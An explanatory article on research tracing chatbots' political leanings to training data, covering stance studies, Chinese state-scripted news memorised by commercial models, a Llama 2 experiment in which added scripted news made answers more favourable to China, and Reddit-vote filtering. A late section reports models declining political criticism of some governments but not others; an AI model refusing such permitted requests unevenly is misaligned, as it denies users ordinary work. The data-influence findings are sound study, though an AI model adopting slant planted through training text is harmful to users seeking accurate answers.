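| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
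| Restrictive financial policy | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | −0.47 |

"Liberal economic policy" here means free markets, so the documents that oppose it mostly come from the left. The slant is strong on the environment and economics, but the documents split almost evenly on migration.

The team tested the models' stances differently, using 239 statements from voting advice websites, which match voters with parties, in seven European countries. Agreeing with "Air traffic is to be taxed more heavily", for example, counts as support for environmental protection. In the first version of the study, the team gave each model every statement in six wordings, including a negated and a reversed one, with twelve different instructions. The model answered each combination 30 times, which made 2,160 answers per statement. If a model agreed 1,620 times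 and disagreed 540 times, its score on that statement would be +0.5.

The final step averages the model's answers to the statements about a policy, giving more weight to statements it answered consistently. By this measure, every Olmo 2 model in the study supported stronger environmental protection, which matched the slant of the documents in its corpora.

The weighting makes it hard to compare the sizes of the two scores. Suppose a model scores +0.9 on one environmental statement and −0.1 on another. The plain average is +0.4, but the weighted average is +0.8. A model could appear more slanted than its corpus because of the formula alone.

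### Eight points on a graph

The average correlation of 0.88 between corpora and models is based on only eight policies. A single correlation of that size, calculated from eight points, would usually have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.98, and a correlation below about 0.71 would not be statistically significant by the usual test. The policies aren't fully independent either, since people who want a bigger welfare state often want more environmental regulation.

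Pythia's correlation was not significant, probably because of how the model answers questions rather than what it was trained on. The stance scores of its corpus, the Pile, and those of RefinedWeb have a correlation of 0.997, so two models that reflected their data equally well should have had nearly the same result. EleutherAI released Pythia only as a base model, and Ceron and colleagues found with Olmo 2 that base models answer this kind of question much less consistently. Pythia may have absorbed the same slant as the others without showing it on a questionnaire.

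Even a perfect correlation would not show whether a model copied or amplified the slant in its data. If a model's stance on every policy were exactly twice as strong as its corpus's, the correlation would still be 1. The result is evidence that models and corpora lean the same way on the same policies, which at most suggests that models inherit their slant from the data.

The classifiers are a further complication because they are language models themselves and presumably learned from similar web text. The revised study used Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-mini to judge the documents' stances. On a test set of 200 documents, their labels were right on average 77% and 78% of the time, but only 69% of the time on law and order. For one policy, the test set contained just 21 supporting and 8 opposing documents. Random mistakes would mostly weaken the correlation, but the classifiers could inflate it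 if they tended to interpret ambiguous documents as expressing the same views as the tested models.

### Why the study points to pretraining

Post-training data is more lopsided than pretraining data, but Ceron and colleagues attribute most of the models' slant to pretraining, mainly because it is already present when pretraining ends. On nearly all of the eight policies, Olmo 2's base model leaned the same way as the assistants built from it, though less strongly.

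Olmo 2's main pretraining corpus is 22.4 terabytes, about 16,000 times the size of its set of example dialogues. If the sample is representative, those dialogues include only about 15,000 slanted documents, and many of them contain little about policy. In the other post-training set, the classifier labeled 250 documents in a cluster about respectful dialogue as left-leaning and 5 as right-leaning. Most were appeals for inclusive language and against stereotypes, which a developer might include for safety or politeness.

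The correlations give the pretraining explanation less support. In the first version of the study, the Olmo 2 model trained on example dialogues had a correlation of 0.84 with the main pretraining corpus and 0.94 with the dialogues. If anything, the model was closer to its post-training data, but with eight data points the difference could easily be chance. In the revised study, the Olmo 3 dialogues had a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies.

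The fine-tuning experiments with partisan questions and answers showed that small amounts of text can also have a large effect when they come last in training. Post-training may therefore have added to the slant, which would explain the finished assistants' stronger stances. It may instead have taught the models to answer more consistently, making an existing slant easier to see. Ceron and colleagues say their test can't separate these explanations. They nevertheless contrast their result with Thilo Hagendorff's 2025 argument that a left-leaning bias is inevitable in aligned models, meaning those trained to be helpful and harmless.

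The best test would be to pretrain several models from scratch on corpora that differ only in their political mix, then give them all the same post-training. The continued-pretraining experiments on news and Reddit posts come closest, but they started from already pretrained models.

### Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) had earlier compared models' political leanings with those of their training data and the public. It used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and gun control. Between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had already said in surveys whether they agreed with each ruling. In one case, the court stopped New York from limiting religious gatherings during the pandemic, and 77.4% of Republicans but 29% of Democrats agreed with the ruling.

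The team found relevant documents in five open corpora by searching for keywords and the names of the parties to each case. Llama 3 70B then rated how strongly each document supported the ruling, from 1 to 5. Each of eight models answered every survey question 30 times. Two versions of OLMo, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with Dolma, their training corpus. Most models' answers did not correlate significantly with those of the survey respondents, whether the public as a whole or either party's supporters.

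The correlation is more reliable with 32 cases than with eight policies, but it is also weaker. At 0.63, it accounts for about 40% of the variation between cases. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, an open corpus that resembles its training data, and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Llama 3 70B was also an awkward choice to rate the documents, because it was one of the eight models being tested.

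GPT-4o matched three of the corpora significantly better than it matched any group of people. OpenAI has not published what it trained the model on, but this result could mean that its data resembles the open corpora.

Xu and colleagues found no significant link between OLMo's answers and its post-training data, but the test had little chance of finding one. One post-training set had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the other for only 10, so the result adds little support to the case for pretraining.

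### Which parties' texts a model finds predictable

Questionnaires work badly on base models, which makes it hard to compare a model before and after post-training. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) instead measured how well models predicted real speeches and manifestos. Their main measure, perplexity, is calculated from the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were picking among 20 equally likely tokens. They tested five base models and the assistant version of each on texts in 37 languages.

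In ten of those languages, they ranked five party families by how well the models predicted their manifestos, giving the top family 4 points and the bottom one none. Social democratic parties averaged between 3.0 and 3.3 points, depending on the model. Nationalist and radical right parties averaged between 0.4 and 0.8 and came last in most languages. Conservatives usually came second, ahead of the liberals and the parties to the left of the social democrats.

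Speeches in the European Parliament show even more clearly that perplexity does not rise or fall steadily from left to right. For the largest base model, Llama 3.1 70B, speeches by the social democratic group had a perplexity of 17.7 and those by the centre-right European People's Party 17.8. A Eurosceptic group to their right was almost as predictable, at 17.9. The Greens were at 21.0 and members without a group at 21.7. The two most predictable groups were also the two biggest, and perhaps the models were simply trained on more text like theirs.

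Post-training hardly changed the pattern. The groups' perplexities in the base models and their assistant versions correlated at about 0.99 for Qwen and Llama and 0.97 for Gemma. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the uneven treatment of parties comes from pretraining. Their evidence is convincing for predictability, but post-training could still greatly change the opinions a model gives users without changing the perplexities, because a model can predict a speech well and still produce a response that disagrees with it.

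Parties whose speeches were less predictable also tended to get worse translations from the assistant models, so this kind of slant can affect people who never ask a chatbot about politics.

### Chatbots in 2026

Tests of commercial chatbots can detect a political lean but can't trace it to a source without access to the training data. In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions designed by researchers to six leading models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that most of them took clearly left-leaning positions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most slanted answers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's model also leaned strongly left. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. xAI's Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, have a reputation as conservative alternatives, but both leaned left more often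 than not.

*Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes the same contrast between ChatGPT and Gemini. Mediaite reports in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* that every chatbot in the test leaned left. If that includes Gemini, its lean can only come from the 7% of its answers that did not present both sides.

Models from rival companies lean the same way, as one would expect if they were all pretrained on much the same web pages. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is harder to explain by shared data. Google may have trained Gemini to present both sides regardless of what its base model had learned, though the test can't confirm this. If so, the slant of the web would be a poor guide to the answers users get.

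*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also criticizes the test itself, arguing that its methodology is unsound. The discussion there points out that a model can score in the exact middle by presenting a range of views that cancel out, by consistently taking centrist positions or by avoiding an answer, and that users would experience these very differently.

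Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably in response to the shift in Washington politics. This is compatible with the *Post*'s results, since a model can move to the right and still end up left of centre.

In February and March 2026, researchers in Denmark tested models from six families on statements from the questionnaires that Danish election candidates fill in. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

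The companies' own figures look much better. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models, and estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. The second figure is a share of a very large total that includes responses to requests for recipes, code and homework help. If one response in a thousand were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

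Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing from opposing political sides, then compares the quality of the two answers. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, the company tested six major models, including its own Claude, and released the data so that competitors could check the results. Another model grades the answers, and the grades can depend on which model is used. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs that Claude marked as uneven and GPT-5 did not, apparently because Claude gave more weight to whether both answers were similar in substance and presentation.

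## State-scripted Chinese news in training data

The Chinese government writes some news articles that newspapers print almost word for word. Researchers can look for that wording in web pages and in models, which gives them a rare chance to trace a chatbot's slant back to particular texts. Waight and colleagues did this in six linked studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026.

The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. The larger contained 530,694 articles printed in party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022. Earlier research had linked these articles to scripts from the central government. The other collection contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and carries officially approved news.

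### State wording on ordinary websites

The first study looked for text from these articles in CulturaX, an open training dataset of web pages with about 189 million Chinese documents. The researchers compared the five-word sequences in each article and web page using cosine similarity, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for identical text. The threshold for a match was 0.2. An article and a web page that each contain 100 different sequences reach it if they share 20, because 20/√(100 × 100) = 0.2. If the page had 400 different sequences, they would need to share 40. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs with similarities between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% involved copying, and the other 94.8%.

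About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is roughly five web pages for every article in the two collections after duplicates are removed. Among documents that named leaders or political institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the name. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The highest rates are partly due to the search terms, since a page that mentions a plenum of the Communist Party's Central Committee is often an official report. But a model would also learn about the plenum from those pages.

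Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one. That figure includes news text wherever it was copied, but Wikipedia text only from Wikipedia's own web addresses, even though other sites copy it too. When the researchers matched Wikipedia's text in the same way as the news articles, the ratio fell to about 12 to one.

Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. The ten websites with the most matches together supplied about 21,000, less than 1% of the matching documents. They included the sites of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer, and a site for reading novels. A developer who blocked every known government and news site would therefore leave most of the state's wording in the data.

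Most of the matching pages combined several pieces of content and overlapped with a state-coordinated article only in some sections, rather than reprinting it. The team thinks the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet explains more of the matches than direct copying from newspapers that have to carry the scripts. The 1.64% is therefore the share of pages with a substantial amount of state wording, not the share that are propaganda. It could include a critic's page that quotes a party document at length, and it would miss an article that paraphrases the official line. The two collections also cover only part of the state's output. Match rates were higher when the team used more than 7 million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and almost 90,000 transcripts of the main evening television news.

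### Phrases that commercial models can complete

Unlike CulturaX, the training data of OpenAI and Anthropic is secret, so the second study tested whether the companies' models could complete state-coordinated phrases. The team selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of the state-coordinated articles and the 1,000 most characteristic of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase, with the temperature set to 0. A phrase counted as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one required changing less than 40% of the characters.

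The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. About half of these completions still counted when the team lowered the limit to 20%. These percentages are a poor measure of how much state media the models trained on, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training text. The paper cites an estimate of 1% for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

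The models completed state-coordinated phrases at least as often as ordinary ones, even though the state's phrases were harder to guess. To check whether official slogans are easier to finish, the team looked up the first half of each phrase in about 9.5 million web pages and recorded every ending that followed it. They found only one ending for 44% of the ordinary phrases, compared with 6.5% of the state-coordinated ones.

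The team also tested the models on randomly chosen three-sentence passages from articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. Together, the five models reproduced 37 different passages from a sample of 6,499 articles. Some of these are weak evidence of memorization. Xi Jinping's telegrams of condolence after a plane fire in Moscow and an explosion in Beirut use nearly the same sentences, so a model could get close by learning how such telegrams are usually worded. But Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, completed a passage about the political education of legal officials with every character correct.

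These completions make it very likely that the companies trained their models on state-coordinated text, whether from the original articles or from copies. The completions don't show that this text changed the models' answers to political questions.

### Adding scripted news to Llama 2

To test for an effect on answers, Waight and colleagues used continued pretraining, as Feng and colleagues had done with partisan American news. They chose Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text, and trained separate copies on three Chinese corpora:

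- scripted news articles
- other articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- web pages from CulturaX of similar length, without the pages that overlapped with state-coordinated media

To save computing power, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. They trained each copy on 64,000 examples and saved a version after every 6,400. They then trained every version on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, mostly in English, so that it could respond to questions. The base model in the comparison went through this last step but was given no extra Chinese text.

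Each version answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o then judged whether its answer or the base model's was more favourable to China. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o should choose each model about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two corpora also made answers more favourable, but by less.

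A rate of 80% shows how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much. Answers to individual questions give a better idea of the size of the change. The table summarises two of them, translated from Chinese. The further training used 64,000 examples for each model.

| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | Yes, to a certain extent |
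| Web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party | Yes, in a multi-party system |
| Non-scripted news | No, it has a hybrid political system | Yes, but candidates need government approval and many rules are unfair |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

The answers about autocracy follow the expected order, but those about elections don't. The model trained on ordinary web pages gave a more positive answer than the one trained on non-scripted news, and wrongly said China has a multi-party system. Single answers vary a lot, so the figures for all 144 questions are better evidence.

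The comparison between the two kinds of news is the most informative part of the experiment because both came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects. Learning Chinese or reading about Chinese politics therefore can't easily explain the gap between them. However, the experiment matched articles by categories as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics". The government may script articles about more flattering events within each category, so some of the gap could come from the choice of events rather than the wording.

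Training on scripted news also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean. Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles, and Korean the fewest. Answers in English changed too, but less than those in Chinese. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China.

The main result held for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. But when the team translated the instructions and answers into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news shrank. Commercial models presumably get far more post-training in Chinese than the experiment used, which could weaken the effect further. They were also trained on far more Chinese text than Llama 2, so a few thousand extra articles would probably change them less. The experiment shows that scripted news can make a model more favourable to the Chinese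 government, but the 80% figure shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT or Claude.

### The same question in Chinese and English

In the Llama experiment, scripted Chinese news had its greatest effect on answers in Chinese. If commercial models had learned from similar text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), includes a simple example. When researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy.

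Waight and colleagues tested this systematically by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that the nine research assistants who compared each pair could not tell which had originally been in Chinese. For questions about China, an average of 75.3% of the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable. For questions about other countries, the average was 52.8%, close to what guessing would produce, although the assistants leaned strongly towards the Chinese-prompted answer on some of these questions and the English-prompted answer on others.

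The team then used language models as judges to test more systems. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese 68.8% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the figures were 72.6% and 84.0%. Larger models memorise more of their training text, which may help explain the increase, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a pattern. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, but there was no clear difference for the United States or Britain. Correcting the automated judgments with a sample of human ones barely changed the results.

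Answers differ less between languages than between some companies' models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more favourable answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions about China. DeepSeek is subject to Chinese regulation, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from training data.

Researchers had written all of these questions, so the fifth study used questions from real users. It took 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese.

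The team estimates that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat begin with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such prompts, 46 asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, and 29 asked for information or an opinion. WildChat's users shared their conversations in return for free access, so they may not be typical. Still, the fifth study shows that the gap isn't limited to blunt test questions such as whether Xi is a dictator.

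### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern outside China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. They asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both the national language and English, using 4,941 prompts in total. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

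The lower a country's press freedom, the more often its own language produced a more favourable answer than English did. For the countries with the most press freedom, the languages differed little, or the English answers were slightly more favourable. The pattern was much weaker for questions about leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging political figures.

Some models might be more positive in certain languages, whatever the subject. To test this, the team asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages and generally didn't find the same relationship with press freedom. When they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, the results stayed much the same, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

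The countries at the two ends of the index differ in more than press freedom. The six with the highest scores are all Nordic or Baltic, and the ten with the lowest are all wholly or mostly in Asia. The two groups also differ in wealth, in how much they publish online and perhaps in how readily people criticise their own country in public. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the state writes the news, because the index also covers things like journalists' safety and the finances of the press. That problem is less serious because the results held with other measures, including how often governments block political information online.

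The team didn't search training data for state media from these 37 countries, so the evidence for them is less complete than for China. Researchers could do that search using *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), an open dataset of 118 million state media articles.

### Why some states have more influence

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence a model most when it publishes a large share of the text on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is rare in training data and that few people outside its country write in.

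Each copy of a sentence gives the model another chance to learn it. CulturaX's developers had already removed duplicates, but a program that looks for duplicate documents can easily miss two pages that share three paragraphs and differ in everything else. Dozens of newspapers may also print the same state script on the same day, so copies accumulate quickly.

Repetition affects a model more when the phrasing is consistent. A hundred articles from one script all make the same sentence more probable, whereas a hundred independent writers who support a policy will give different reasons in different words. Krestnikov's small models likewise learned a consistent false rule more readily than scattered mistakes.

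A government's wording tends to make up a larger share of the text in its language when few people abroad write in that language. Suppose the wording appears on 24% of the political pages written in the country. If nobody elsewhere writes in the language, the wording appears on 24% of all the political pages in that language that a model could be trained on. If half of the pages come from abroad and none of those foreign pages use the wording, the share falls to 12%. Cuba's state press competes with newspapers from Spain, Mexico and Argentina, but Turkmenistan's has few foreign rivals in Turkmen.

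Censorship increases the state's share of the training data by removing competing text. Paywalls and lawsuits can have a similar effect. State outlets often make their articles free, while many independent newspapers charge for theirs. Some newspapers, such as the *New York Times*, are also suing AI companies to stop them from using their articles without payment.

The team tested whether language matters in the same way for a subject without propaganda, the age at which children should receive vaccines. They collected official schedules from 59 countries and asked three models about them in each country's main language. The more a language was concentrated in one country, the more likely the models were to give that country's schedule, at least where it differed from the American one. Even in those cases, the models gave the American schedule between 50.8% and 68.8% of the time. Language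 concentration seems to increase a country's influence, but here the effect was often too weak to overcome the models' bias toward American information.

### Other explanations for the gap

The gap between Chinese and English answers could also come from ordinary Chinese writers, if they view China more favourably than people who write in English. The Llama experiment suggests this isn't the full explanation, because scripted articles had a stronger effect than other Chinese news and web pages. But it can't show how much of a commercial model's gap comes from state media and how much from ordinary patriotism. The two are also hard to separate in principle, since decades of state media have probably influenced what Chinese people write.

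A model might also infer the user's nationality from the language and adjust its answers to please them. On its own, this would make answers about Sweden more favourable in Swedish, and answers about Turkmenistan more favourable in Turkmen. The 37-country study found little or no such effect for the countries with the freest press. The explanation could still hold if models had learned that Swedes are more comfortable with criticism of their country, but they would have learned that from Swedish text, which a free press helped to produce.

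Differences in post-training are harder to rule out. A company might use fewer examples in Chinese, or instruct its raters differently about Chinese politics, and outsiders can't check. These choices could explain some of the difference in the opinions in the models' answers, but they would not explain why the models could complete state-coordinated phrases.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe how a commercial model would have turned out without state-controlled media in its training data. The evidence for inheritance is still strong, because each rival explanation fits only some of the six sets of results. The studies don't measure amplification, because that would require comparing the models' answers with their Chinese training text, which the companies haven't published.

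The researchers also found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, according to ABC News. China's scripts were meant for newspaper readers. Now that governments know such text can influence American models, they have a reason to publish more of it. State-controlled pages can also influence an answer when a chatbot searches the web, but these studies didn't test that effect.

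### Newer models and refusals to criticise

The American models in the published tests date from 2024 or earlier. Waight and colleagues repeated the phrase-completion test, the comparison between Chinese and English, and the 37-country study with the newest models available when the paper came out, and they report on a companion website that the results held. Companies could remove the gap between languages by having their systems translate every question into English first. The team notes that this would hide the most visible symptom without removing the state's text from the training data.

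In July 2026, a study by the Meta Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found a different problem. According to ABC News, the board gave ten commercial models seven requests for political criticism, such as writing critical pamphlets and limericks or giving reasons to join a protest. The requests were in English and came from a user in Australia. The models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in places such as Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States than in countries that punish such criticism, including Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write any against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

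The board could not determine the cause. It suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies might have considered their legal and commercial risks. The second explanation seems more likely for outright refusals, because developers usually train models to refuse during post-training. A company with users in Thailand also has good reason to worry about the country's laws against insulting the king. Training data could still contribute, since English-language websites contain a lot of satire about Trump and presumably much less about Cambodia's leaders. But that wouldn't explain why the models also criticised the authorities in Chile.

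The board's results therefore add little support to the claim that state media influences models through their training data. The requests were in English, the language in which American models had been less favourable to China. Refusing to criticise a government is also different from praising it, and a model that won't write a pamphlet against Xi Jinping may still answer, when asked in English, that China is not a democracy.

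## Reddit votes as a filter on training text

Reddit consists of thousands of discussion forums called subreddits, whose users vote posts and comments up or down. An item's score, or karma, is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes, and helps determine how many people see it. Several AI developers have also used these scores to choose training text, so Reddit's voters can influence models trained on very little text from Reddit itself.

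### Who uses Reddit and who writes on it

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 US adults in the first half of 2026 and found that 25% use Reddit. *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reported 26% for the previous year and 18% for 2021.

Reddit use varies most by age and education. The site reaches 40% of adults under 30 but 6% of those aged 65 or over, and 36% of college graduates but 12% of people who didn't study beyond high school. The gap between men (27%) and women (23%) is much smaller. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 32% use Reddit, compared with 20% on the Republican side. If the two groups are the same size, about 62% of Reddit's partisan users are on the Democratic side. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, found the same lean in national election surveys, although it had weakened since 2020.

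Most users write little. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, counted every comment on the site in 2021. About 10 million people commented in an average month. The busiest 20% of them wrote 84% of the comments, while about half wrote only one. The imbalance was greater in larger subreddits. For a subreddit with *U* commenters, the typical number of comments in a month was about

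*U* + 0.33 *U*^1.27

The average number of comments per person rises from about two with 100 commenters to more than eight with 100,000. A small core of users writes most of the extra comments.

This core's views could differ from those of the wider audience. Törnberg found that people with the strongest partisan feelings posted most about politics on Facebook and X, but the surveys did not ask about posting on Reddit. Cinus, Monti and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit*, found about 6,100 users who had mentioned their party in posts or comments between 2016 and 2020. Of these, 55% were Democrats and 45% Republicans. That split is closer to even than the survey figures, but people who announce their party may not be typical of those who write on Reddit.

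### From 60/40 to 100/0

Suppose a subreddit has 100 members, of whom 60 support a new rail line and 40 oppose it. They write comments in the same proportions, and everyone votes on every comment purely by side. Each supporting comment then scores +20 (60 upvotes minus 40 downvotes), and each opposing comment scores −20. If a developer keeps only comments with a score of at least 3, the corpus will include every supporting comment and no opposing ones. Even a 52/48 split would have the same result, because the scores would be +4 and −4.

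A model that copied the remaining comments perfectly would support the line every time. It would be inheriting the bias rather than amplifying it, because the votes and the cut-off enlarged the majority before training began. Raising the sampling temperature would not bring back the opposing view if the model had never learned it.

In practice, many comments get only a few votes, so luck affects which ones pass the filter. If five randomly chosen members vote on each comment, a score of 3 requires at least four upvotes. Supporting comments reach that threshold 34% of the time and opposing comments 9% of the time, which leaves a corpus split about 85/15.

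People also upvote comments for being funny or useful. Suppose only 25 members vote by side, 15 for the line and 10 against, while the other 75 upvote anything well written. A good supporting comment then scores +80 and a good opposing one +70. Both easily pass the filter, and the corpus stays at 60/40. But if the developer takes only the top-scoring comment in each thread, the supporting one is chosen wherever both sides have written something good, so a weak preference among voters can produce a 100/0 corpus.

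If a second subreddit of the same size splits 40/60, a minimum score keeps only comments with the opposite view there. Together, the two subreddits then contain equal amounts of each view, but the disagreement within each is lost. A model trained on the result might give one subreddit's view almost every time a prompt resembled that subreddit, and the opposite view when it resembled the other.

A comment's score depends on where and when it was posted as well as on what it says. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a model to predict which comments would score well, and its predictions improved when they added the subreddit's name and the time of posting. Machado and colleagues point out that some subreddits require a minimum karma before a user can submit posts. People with unpopular opinions may therefore be unable to post there.

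### WebText and the pages behind the links

OpenAI trained GPT-2, announced in 2019, on WebText, a corpus of web pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the score as a rough sign that other users found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny". OpenAI chose this method over using Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, because much of the archive's text was unintelligible and, as Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, sorting it by hand would have been far too expensive.

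The 45 million links came from posts up to December 2017. The team removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages and did some further cleaning, which left about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. *WebText Background*, by the developers of OpenWebText2, a newer version of the corpus, calls Reddit's voting "decentralized curation by design".

WebText contains the linked pages but not the Reddit discussions about them, so if someone posted a *Guardian* article, GPT-2 trained on the article but not on the comments under the post. By contrast, the models that underwent continued pretraining on partisan Reddit posts learned from what users had written.

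The 60/40 example is also a poor guide to WebText. A page needs only three points on one post to be included, so an article that does badly in one subreddit can still get in through another. Users may even upvote a link to show others how bad the page is. Which links users chose to post probably influenced the corpus more than majority voting did.

Reddit's users were also less varied when they chose these links. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites 2016 figures in which 71% of users were men, 43% called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. OpenAI did not release the full WebText, so the paper examines OpenWebText, an open copy. The BBC and *The Guardian* supplied the most documents, about 1.5% each, followed by the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and Reuters. The *Daily Mail* was the only clearly right-leaning outlet among the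 ten largest sources.

This list could be the result of a liberal audience or of how many articles these outlets publish. The ten websites together supplied only about 11% of the documents, too few to show how the whole corpus leaned.

### A filter that learned from Reddit's links

Training GPT-3, released in 2020, required far more text than Reddit users had linked to, so OpenAI returned to Common Crawl and filtered its pages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish unfiltered Common Crawl pages from good examples, which came from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books. To help decide which pages to keep, the classifier gave every page in the archive a score between 0 and 1.

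A random draw decided whether each page stayed, with the odds depending on its score. At the setting OpenAI chose, the probability of keeping a page was

1 / (2 − *s*)^9

The filter always kept a page with a perfect score. The chance of keeping a page fell to 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at zero. The team wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also a few that looked unlike the good examples. The filter discarded about 98.7% of the data, according to *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021).

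This greatly extended Reddit's influence, because a page that no Reddit user had ever linked to could now get into the training data if it resembled pages they had linked to. The developers of the Pile relied on Reddit even more when they filtered their own Common Crawl pages. *The Pile* (2021) reports that they used only pages linked from Reddit as good examples, since adding the rest of their collection made little difference to the scores. Their filter was milder than OpenAI's and kept about 24% of the pages.

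### School newspapers

To find out whose writing such a filter is more likely to keep, Gururangan and colleagues needed text by many kinds of people and information about where they lived. They used 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high school newspapers had published online between 2010 and 2019, and looked up local house prices and education levels by each school's postcode. They then rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description, using equal amounts of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books as examples of good text, and scored every article.

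Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. Doubling an article's length added about 9 points.

Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, even when the researchers adjusted for the other factors. Each effect was small. Average scores rose by one percentage point for every 14-point increase in the urban share of a county's population, every 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees, or every doubling of house prices. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones. Together, these factors explained only about 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

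The effects add up, though. One school might have 2,000 pupils in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical house costs $800,000. Another might have 250 pupils in a fully rural county where 20% have degrees and a typical house costs $100,000. The study's estimates put the first school's average score about 14 points higher. OpenAI's random draw would magnify that difference. An article with a score of 0.34 would be about twice as likely to be kept as one with a score of 0.20, although both would have a chance of 1% or less.

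Newspapers in Democratic-leaning counties also tended to score higher. Those counties are often urban and well educated, so the scores may reflect the same differences in writing rather than politics.

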